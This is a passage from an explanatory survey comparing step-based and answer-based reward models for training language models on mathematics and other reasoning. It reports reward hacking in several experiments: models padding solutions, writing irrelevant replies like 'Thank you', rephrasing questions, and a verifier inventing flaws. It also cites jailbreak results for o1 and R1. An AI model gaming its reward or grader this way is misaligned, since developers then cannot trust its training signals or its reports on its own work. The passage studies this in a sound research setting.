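After each round, the researchers also retrained the process reward model and chose solutions to label that it rated highly but that had the wrong answer. Each of these must have contained a mistake that the model had missed. About 14% of the labeled solutions ended in a right answer, although 73% of the steps were correct. The final training data had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It included 4,500 problems from MATH's test set, leaving 500 for the evaluation.

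The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a score of about 0.85, while steps at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 give 0.59, so one doubtful step is enough to rank a solution low. Multiplying also favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.98 give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67. When Lightman and colleagues used the lowest step probability instead of the product, the result fell only from 78.2% to 77.6%.

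The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The main result is that the process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. A larger sample contains more right solutions but also more wrong ones that look convincing, so the quality of the reward model matters more.

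### How fair the comparison was

The large-scale comparison did not use matched data. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the process reward model had, and the two sets did not overlap. Lightman and colleagues defended this choice by saying they had tried to train each model as well as they could. Training the outcome reward model only on the step-labeled solutions would have been unfair to it, because so few of those solutions had right answers, and adding them to its existing data did not help. Still, the experiment can't separate the benefit of step labels from the benefit of choosing instructive mistakes.

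The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with matched data, using models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model in place of human labelers. A small generator produced between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and they trained three series of reward models on identical solutions. The first series received step labels from the large model. The second received one label per solution, positive only if the large model found no faulty step. The third received one label per solution based only on the final answer.

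Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and grading whole solutions with the large model worked better than grading them with the answer key. The difference between the two whole-solution methods measures the harm from marking solutions correct when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The difference between step labels and the large model's whole-solution grades matters more for the debate, because the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. This is strong evidence that knowing where an error occurs improves training, as Lightman and colleagues' credit-assignment explanation predicts.

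The experiment is weaker evidence about cost. The large model could label steps almost for free, but it had first learned from the 800,000 human labels. The experiment shows that a step label is more useful than an answer label for the same solution, but it doesn't show that step labels are a better use of the same money. Lightman and colleagues argued that without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to judge a solution wrong, so locating the first one takes little extra work. That is a good argument for tasks without answer keys, but MATH has one, and nobody tested what else the labeling budget could have bought. The generator was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the result also applies only to choosing among solutions, not to writing better ones.

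In the small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling was about 2.6 times as efficient when they selected convincing wrong solutions as when they chose solutions at random. They also tried retraining the selection model during labeling, but this was unstable and brought no improvement.

Some MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training text, so the researchers also tested the large reward models on recent exams: Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and two mathematics competitions, AMC10 and AMC12. Here each method chose among 100 solutions.

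| Exam | Problems | Outcome reward model | Majority voting | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 71.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% |

On all three AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting. The process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 9 to 18 points but majority voting by only 4 to 8, so its larger lead may be due as much to the weakness of the outcome reward model as to the strength of step labels. On the AMC problems, however, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 4 points and majority voting by 20.

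A developer could use whichever alternative worked better, and the process reward model beat that alternative by between 4 and 8 points on every exam and by 5.8 points on MATH. These leads are consistent but smaller than some of the individual comparisons suggest. The exam samples are also small, and the leads over voting amount to three problems in calculus, five in chemistry and two in physics.

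### Reconciling the two studies

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thought their results seemed to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind because the two studies used different amounts of supervision. The DeepMind study had 9,856 step labels, and OpenAI had about eighty times as many. In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, a little process supervision also scored about the same as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision scored higher only when there was more of it.

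OpenAI described the earlier tie as process supervision matching outcome supervision with less data, while DeepMind described it as outcome supervision matching process supervision with less labeling. Both descriptions are accurate, since the process reward model needed fewer solutions but much more human work on each. OpenAI's description is a little generous to process supervision, because DeepMind's process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and so had already benefited from that model's training on answers.

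The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. By the earlier count of bits, step labels should help more on MATH than on GSM8K. Later work on both datasets found this pattern.

### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for automatic ones. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the completion method described earlier. A second model, the *completer*, finished the solution from each step eight times, and the step counted as good if any attempt reached the right answer. A ten-step solution therefore needs 80 completions.

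To test the labels, they graded 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a large completer and four attempts per step, the automatic labels were right 86% of the time. More attempts made the labels less accurate, because a completer can recover from a bad step. If it recovers 10% of the time, a bad step has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of being wrongly approved after four attempts and a 57% chance after eight.

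The resulting process reward model still beat an outcome reward model. On GSM8K, its lead was between 0.7 and 1.4 points with three different generators. On the same 500 MATH problems that OpenAI used, it was between 1.7 and 4.1 points:

| Generator | Voting | Outcome model | Process model | Outcome model and voting | Process model and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
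| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The size of the process reward model's lead again depends on the baseline. The outcome reward model alone did slightly worse than majority voting for two of the three generators. Combining each reward model with voting improved both and reduced the process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

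The process reward model's lead also depended on the generator staying the same. Wang and colleagues improved a smaller generator, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning and then tested the old reward models on its new solutions. Before this training, the process reward model scored 37.3% on the MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for voting. Afterwards it scored 41.1%, below voting at 42.3% and slightly below the outcome reward model. The researchers thought the generator had become too strong for the reward model. They also found that using a small reward model to choose among a large generator's solutions gave worse results than voting. A developer who relies on a process reward model may therefore have to keep retraining it as the generator improves.

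Automatic labels are mixed evidence for a negative alignment tax. They remove most of the labeling cost and keep some of the performance gain. But since nobody has to read the steps, a developer who cares only about performance could get that gain without any human oversight.

### Noisy labels and misleading scores

Human labels may still be better than automatic ones. Wang and colleagues got better results on MATH with their automatic data than with OpenAI's human labels, but they had four times as much automatic data. Their data also came from models like the ones they tested, while the human labels were for solutions written by GPT-4. They acknowledged that the effect of errors in the automatic labels was still unknown.

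Alibaba's Qwen team later reported less favourable results in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Process reward models trained on labels from sampled completions typically performed worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model that judged the steps. The model completing a solution can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or fail after a right one, so the labels can be wrong. *SCAN* (2025) also reports a significant gap between automatic and human labels, and attributes the errors mainly to the limitations of the completing model.

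One problem is that the label depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may reach the right answer from a step where a weak one fails, but that doesn't change whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) used a language model to find places where a completion corrected an earlier mistake, and lowered the labels that had benefited from this. Together with a training method that gradually revised doubtful labels, this raised a standard measure of how well the reward model told right steps from wrong ones by up to 27 percentage points. In these studies, better labels came from reading the steps, which suggests that checkability does contribute to performance.

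The Qwen team also criticized best-of-N as a test. A perfect step checker would reject both the solution described earlier that reaches 14 by dropping a minus sign and one that is sound until it miscopies the last line. If it had to choose between them, it would get credit under best-of-N only for choosing the first, which has the right answer. A reward model that accepts lucky solutions can therefore score higher than one that rejects them. OpenAI's 78.2% has the same limitation, because it counts right answers whether or not the solutions are sound. The process reward model might have a larger advantage in soundness, but the experiment did not measure that.

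How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning leads to right answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such mismatches were extremely rare on MATH problems for all the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, judged the solutions by comparing them with reference solutions. But *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, which covers grade-school to olympiad problems, contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. The two results are compatible if mismatches are more common on harder problems, or if many of the wrong steps in ProcessBench are slips that the solution later corrects.

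### Correct steps that do not help

A step can also be correct and still make a solution fail. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) showed this in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, a player could reach 24 by multiplying all four numbers. The first move 1 + 1 = 2 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 2, 4 and 6, which cannot make 24.

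Yu and colleagues compared two kinds of step label, one for whether a step was correct and one for whether it was correct and helped to reach the answer. The two labels matched 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

They then trained process and outcome reward models on the same solutions. The two were nearly tied at ranking complete solutions to GSM8K problems. The process reward model was 0.9 points ahead with 20 samples and 1.1 points behind with 100. In the Game of 24, the outcome reward model led by 5 points with 20 samples and by 2 with 100, although the margins of error at 20 samples were nearly as large as the lead.

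The difference was much clearer when the reward model guided unfinished solutions. In the Game of 24, a reward model trained only on whether steps were correct failed to guide the generator to right answers. One trained on final answers succeeded, because its score for an unfinished solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Labels marking whether each step was both correct and helpful worked about equally well and needed less training, but they would be harder for people to provide.

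This is a problem for the idea that checkable work is also better work. Graders can easily check whether a step is valid, but performance may improve most from knowing whether the step will help solve the problem, which is much harder to judge. In grade-school mathematics, valid steps and helpful steps are almost the same, so experiments there can't distinguish them.

### Outside mathematics

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas including law, history, health and engineering. They tested four kinds of reward model. Two gave a score directly, one trained on step labels and the other on a single label per solution. The other two were *generative*, meaning they wrote out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. One gave a verdict on each step and the other only on the whole solution.

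They began with mathematics, using OpenAI's human labels. A solution counted as correct only if people had approved every step, so the step labels and whole-solution labels again differed only in whether they located the first mistake. Among the models that gave a score directly, the one trained on step labels did better overall, as OpenAI had found. The generative models did better still, but among them the one that judged whole solutions did slightly better than the one that judged steps.

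That winning model also worked through the steps. Its training data came from a larger model, which wrote out checks of many solutions, and the researchers kept the checks that ended in the correct verdict. When they replaced a solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, both kinds of outcome model became much less accurate, which showed that the models relied on the reasoning. Readable steps were useful even without step labels, much as in the DeepMind study.

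Across the 14 subjects, the advantage of step labels disappeared. The two models that gave a score directly performed about equally well, the generative model that judged steps was worse, and the generative model that judged whole solutions was the most reliable. The pattern held for solutions by several language models. Earlier work on a system called VersaPRM had shown that training a process reward model on many subjects improves its results across them, but it did not include a comparison with outcome reward models.

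One likely reason is the quality of the labels. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, so a language model marked the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions, like those for OpenAI's labelers, were to reject a step that took too much effort to verify. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the process reward model that gave a score directly got much worse. The comparison therefore tests automatic step labels outside mathematics, and step grading by human experts could still do better.

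The length of a solution also matters. If a process reward model correctly approves a sound step 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will approve every step of a sound ten-step solution 82% of the time, but of a sound fifty-step solution only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the error of a process reward model grows with length while that of an outcome reward model does not. The theorem is weak evidence, because it assumes that an outcome reward model's random error stays bounded however long the solution is. Their measurements, which are better evidence, showed that both process models became considerably less accurate than the outcome models on longer solutions.

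Process reward models also usually treat everything after the first mistake as wrong, so they do badly on solutions that contain a mistake and later correct it. In ProcessBench, larger models did worse than smaller ones on these solutions, perhaps because the larger models had learned this assumption more thoroughly.

The generative process model was also at a disadvantage for a reason that has little to do with step grading. The researchers kept a written check for training only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels. Checks of long solutions rarely passed this filter, so the model trained mostly on short solutions and then had to judge long ones. A better way of selecting the training data might reduce its disadvantage.

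Multiple-choice questions should, if anything, have favoured step labels, because with ten options a solution can reach the right answer by luck far more easily than in most mathematics problems, which makes answer labels less reliable. Lee and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or other work without a definite answer, where outcome labels would be harder to obtain too. For short solutions with clean labels, they recommend a process reward model that gives a score directly, and for long solutions with frequent self-corrections, they recommend an outcome reward model. OpenAI's line-by-line solutions with human labels fit the first case, while solutions from newer reasoning models, which often revise their work, are closer to the second.

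## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward each step

In most of the mathematics experiments, a reward model ranked finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, its scores train the model that writes the solutions, so the reward model's mistakes do much more harm. When a developer picks the best of 100 solutions, a mistake matters only if one of the 100 benefits from it. During training, the model writes new solutions in every round and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. It therefore tends to find and repeat any kind of text the reward model overrates, even if that text doesn't help solve problems, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*.

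How much this problem affects step rewards depends partly on how the developer combines them. Suppose a reward model scores every step 0.9. One solution has five useful steps, and another reaches the same answer in twenty steps, most of them padding.

| Way of combining scores | Five useful steps | Twenty padded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

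Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, which here gives the padded solution four times the reward of the short one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing also accumulates the reward model's errors, so a model can gain reward from steps that are scored too high. Multiplying the scores removes the incentive to pad, but a one-step solution would score 0.9, so the model might learn to put everything into one long step. Taking the minimum neither rewards nor penalizes padding. None of these rules corrects the reward model's errors. If the reward model gave an empty solution 0.95, that solution would beat both of the others under the product and the minimum.

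### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for right answers

The best-known result in this area came from rewarding answers rather than individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and showed it no worked examples of reasoning. Fixed rules set two equally weighted rewards. For the first, a program compared the final answer with an answer key or ran the model's code on test cases. The second depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags.

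For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same advantage, so a useless step in a right solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

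Despite this crude feedback, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although training did not directly reward these changes. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

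DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, DeepSeek wrote that a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought these advantages too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

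The scale of R1-Zero's training supports the point about human labels. The model generated about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 solutions per question. That is about 70 times the 75,000 solutions that OpenAI's labelers had graded.

But this is weak evidence that step rewards perform worse. DeepSeek described the attempts as early failures, said they didn't imply that the approach couldn't work, and gave no scores for them. It also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, again because it feared reward hacking. So it was mainly choosing between fixed rules and learned graders, and fixed rules are much easier to write for answers than for steps.

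R1-Zero shows that step rewards aren't necessary for strong mathematical reasoning. However, its pretrained model may have already learned to reason from text written by other AI models, since DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To check for this, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had come out before OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model.

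### The claim about o1

The 2024 LessWrong post on negative alignment taxes called o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, doesn't support this. It describes large-scale reinforcement learning that "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought", and reports that performance improved with more training and with more time to think. This description fits training with step rewards, but it also fits R1-Zero's training, which rewarded only answers and formatting.

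Outside observers had to guess how o1 was trained because OpenAI had published little explicit information about it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET wrote that observers thought o1 had learned from people's examples of step-by-step reasoning, which would be a form of process supervision but wouldn't require rewarding each step. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says that outsiders don't know exactly how o1 works, but its account is that o1 learned through reinforcement to search for solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search algorithm.

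DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on the 2024 AIME without rewards for correct steps, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. So o1's high scores aren't evidence that OpenAI used step rewards, though it may have.

The post also cited o1's improved resistance to jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, adding jailbreak instructions to dangerous questions raised the share of unsafe responses from 9.0% to 12.1% for o1 and from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 without its external safety filter. Step rewards may not explain o1's better result. It refused 79.8% of the jailbreak prompts, and DeepSeek presumed that it also relied on strict filters outside the model. The companies' safety training may also have differed in many ways. A fair test would train the same model with and without step rewards, and OpenAI has published no such comparison for o1.

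### Step rewards that estimate the chance of success

Other researchers did compare step rewards with answer rewards on the same model, and several found that step rewards worked better. How step rewards affect checkability depends on where they come from. Rewards based on someone's judgment of a step favour work that a reader would approve. Some step rewards instead estimate the chance of a right answer, so they favour any step that tends to lead to one, even if a reader couldn't follow it.

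Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, used the second kind. They trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics problems. The baseline was reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. For both models, adding step rewards improved final accuracy by more than 7% and matched the baseline's accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. Earlier attempts with automatic step rewards had improved on answer rewards by only 1 to 2%.

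Their step reward measures progress (the advantage described earlier), which is how much a step changes the chance of success. If the reward were only the chance of success after the step, a step that lowers the chance from 80% to 75% would earn more than one that raises it from 20% to 40%, because it started from a better position.

A second model, the *prover*, estimates the chance of success by completing the solution many times. If the prover is the model being trained, the step rewards add nothing, because standard reinforcement learning already credits steps in this way. A prover that is too weak almost always fails, and one that is too strong almost always succeeds, so neither kind of prover separates good steps from bad ones. Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of success after a good step and 5% after a poor one. A prover that takes the best of four attempts by this model succeeds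 34% of the time after the good step and 19% after the poor one, so the difference is much clearer. With a hundred attempts, it succeeds at least 99% of the time after either step, and the difference almost disappears. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even when the 9-billion-parameter model was being trained.

Progress rewards seem to help mainly by making the model explore more. Answer rewards discourage every step of a failed solution equally, while progress rewards encourage its good steps, so the model keeps trying promising approaches that haven't yet worked. After training with progress rewards, the 2-billion-parameter model was also over 7% more likely to find at least one right answer in any number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained only on answers did worse than it had before reinforcement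 learning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar.

This approach still allowed reward hacking when the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so each rephrasing earned a high reward without progress. This fits Jia and colleagues' warning about rewarding the raw success rate.

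Setlur and colleagues argued that step rewards should not mainly judge whether steps are correct, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. A human grader would mark down many such steps. The gains they reported are therefore good evidence that frequent feedback improves performance, but not that checkable work does. The sixfold saving also excludes the completions needed to train the model that predicts progress.

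Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided those completions with a method called PRIME. They trained a second language model to predict whether whole solutions are right, and then used it to divide the credit among tokens. The reward for a token is

*β* × ln(*p* / *p*₀)

where *p* is the probability that the trained model gives the token, *p*₀ is the probability from a reference model, and *β* sets the scale. If the trained model gives a token 40% and the reference model gives it 20%, the reward is 0.69*β*. If the probabilities are 10% and 20%, it is −0.69*β*. The token rewards add up to the score for the whole solution, and the training fits that score to the answer labels.

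PRIME needs only answer labels, so it can keep updating the second model on new solutions. If the model being trained finds text that scores too highly but leads to wrong answers, the next update lowers that score. Cui and colleagues found these updates essential to the method's success. Estimating step rewards from completions would have taken about ten times as many samples.

The PRIME experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and 150,000 problems with four solutions each. Compared with rewarding only answers, training with PRIME was 2.5 times as efficient and led to 6.9% better performance on hard mathematics problems. The 15.1% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the model before any reinforcement learning, so it includes any gain that rewarding answers alone would have produced.

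PRIME is further from human judgment than progress rewards are, since nobody could say whether a single token is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classifies it as an implicit method, meaning one that infers step rewards without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had earlier tested the same kind of reward model and found that adding step labels did not further improve how well it chose among solutions to MATH problems. Answer labels therefore seemed to be enough, at least for this design.

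*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME also needs answers that are either right or wrong. Its own method learns step rewards by comparing two attempts at a task to see which is better. This could extend the approach to tasks without a right answer, but the rewards would still come from comparing results, and no one would judge the steps.

### Step rewards that come from people's judgments

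In the experiment most relevant to checkability, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a process reward model on 800,000 human step labels collected by OpenAI, then used it in reinforcement learning. The model was good at ranking solutions, and when it chose among 1,024 for each MATH problem, it picked a right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

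When the researchers added up the reward model's scores in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the models' average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. The reward model scored general planning higher than attempts at a solution, which often contained mistakes, so the models learned to plan without solving anything.

The researchers then used the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the scores gives the first step credit for all three, or 1.9, even though it led to a bad step. Taking the minimum gives the first two steps 0.2 each, and the third gets nothing because it came after the worst step. The total no longer grows with the number of steps.

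With this change, step rewards became competitive. Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems: one with step rewards alone, one with answer rewards alone, and one with a mixture in which only a tenth of the problems had answer keys. The table gives the average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Step rewards | Answer rewards | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
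| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards, so their main benefit was speed. Methods with step rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as answer rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Combining the two rewards gave higher final accuracy on all three models. The largest lead over answer rewards, five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came almost entirely from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems where the combination solved nine more. Without AMC23, that lead is 0.6 points. On the other two models, the lead is about three to four points with or without AMC23. This is decent evidence that human step labels can improve final performance, though it comes from one team and fairly small models.

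The minimum rule only delayed reward hacking. In the runs with step rewards alone, the models eventually began to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. In the run the researchers plotted, this happened at training step 270. The step rewards kept rising while the number of right answers fell sharply. The reward model processes text from left to right and scores each step before any later text is available. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, so it scored well. Using answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

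The table shows the best saved version from each of Cheng and colleagues' runs, so the 49.3% for step rewards alone leaves out any later collapse. A developer could also stop training before a collapse, but would need some right answers to know when. That would be much harder on problems without an answer key, where step grading should be most useful.

Another run, in which step rewards counted double in the mixture, failed differently. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, the reward model's training data contained no such repetition, and training collapsed within five training steps. Answer rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but they don't penalize bad writing around a right answer.

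Much of PRIME's advantage over its own baseline might disappear against a better baseline. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on answer rewards from the same starting point as PRIME's published model, using far fewer training problems. Their model averaged 48.3% on the same five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for PRIME's. However, the two training procedures differed in too many ways for a clean comparison.

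### A gain in answers with worse reasoning

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found a much larger gain from step rewards in a small study, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can calculate. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, and every run lasted 580 training steps and used five solutions per problem. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with step rewards alone and 53.8% with answer rewards alone.

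The step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose results matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. This is somewhere between human judgment and a mechanical check, because a person wrote the reference solution but steps were scored by matching. A valid step from a different approach got no credit. Step rewards gave the model more information than answer rewards did, because the reference solutions supplied intermediate results. A developer who wanted only accuracy could use those results just as well.

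The paper's measurements contradict its abstract, which says that step rewards also produced more valid reasoning and solutions closer to the reference length. On 45 test questions, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained on step rewards had valid reasoning overall, compared with 40% for answer rewards and 56% before training. Its solutions also deviated most from the reference length. They often repeated steps or contradicted themselves, probably because each matching step earned credit however badly the steps fitted together. A mixture with 90% weight on steps and 10% on answers produced the highest share of solutions with valid reasoning, 60%, with 61.1% accuracy.

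If these results hold up, step rewards alone improved performance but made the work harder to check, while adding a small answer reward restored the work's validity and lowered performance by less than three points. But each setting had only one run, and 45 questions is a small sample. Oddly, a mixture with 10% weight on steps scored 49.3%, worse than no step rewards. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but chance variation between runs could also explain the low score, in which case the ten-point gap would be less reliable too.

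The DeepMind study of GSM8K had found no clear advantage for step-based feedback in reinforcement learning with a model 140 times as large. Small models may benefit more from being given intermediate results because they rarely reach the right answer without them.

### Grading whole proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare with a key, so a grader has to read the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs and used its scores as rewards for a model that writes them.

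Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs using a *rubric*, a written set of grading criteria. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

Under this reward, the verifier could get the full reward on a proof that deserved 0 by giving it 0 and inventing a flaw. The researchers had mathematicians grade some of the verifier's analyses, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the score. After they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. The verifier thus became easier to trust, at an alignment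 tax of about zero. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier that measured the quality of the analyses had also helped to set the reward.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its proof counted for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%. Assuming that the self-assessment describes any flaws accurately, the rewards are:

| Quality of the proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
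|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the model can't find a correct proof, it therefore gets a higher reward when it reports this. It gets the highest reward for fixing a flaw it has found. Before this training, the model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes in them.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. These results took a lot of computation. The model started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and then did up to 16 rounds of revision. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs.

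Checkability probably contributed more here than in any of the experiments with numerical answers, since the reward came entirely from reading the argument. Each proof got a single score, so feedback was no more frequent than with an answer reward, and finer credit assignment can't explain the benefit. Shao and colleagues' results show that rewarding checkable proofs can produce excellent performance. But they didn't train a comparable model on answer rewards alone, so the results don't show how much of that performance another method would have achieved.

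Labeling also became automatic over time. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws they reported. A proof passed if no analysis contained a confirmed flaw, and failed if enough of them did. This process replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts. It worked because confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. However, if the verifier misses a flaw in every analysis, the proof will earn full marks and the model may learn to repeat the flaw.

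### Rubrics outside mathematics

With a rubric, a model can in principle grade almost any task. A rubric for a medical question might award points for asking about other medicines, naming the most likely cause and saying when to seek urgent help. Readers can see which criteria an answer met, so the grading is easier to inspect than a single overall preference. But rubrics usually grade the finished answer, so the reasoning behind it may be no easier to check. A model could also learn to mention every item that rubrics tend to reward, whether or not it matters for the patient.

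DeepSeek's experience with R1 suggests that such gaming would be a serious problem. A language model worked well as a judge when it could compare a short answer with a reference answer, but this method didn't extend well to long or open-ended writing. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek used a reward model that predicted preferences. It applied this model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because training with it for longer led to reward hacking. The R1 paper describes reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

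The meta-verifier might help where people can agree on whether an alleged flaw is real. A missing drug interaction is fairly easy to confirm, but two good editors may disagree about whether an essay's opening is too slow. On questions like the second, the grader's scores can only reflect somebody's preference, and a model trained on them learns to satisfy that preference.

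## Human preference studies of models trained with RLHF

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's preferences. Researchers also tend to test the results by asking people which of two outputs they prefer, whereas in the mathematics experiments a computer could count the correct answers.

### What a preference study measures

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example responses for about 13,000 prompts, and ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. It gives each output a score *r*, and the difference between two scores predicts which output people will choose:

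probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The prediction is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write high-scoring responses to 31,000 customer prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained to imitate the contractors' examples.

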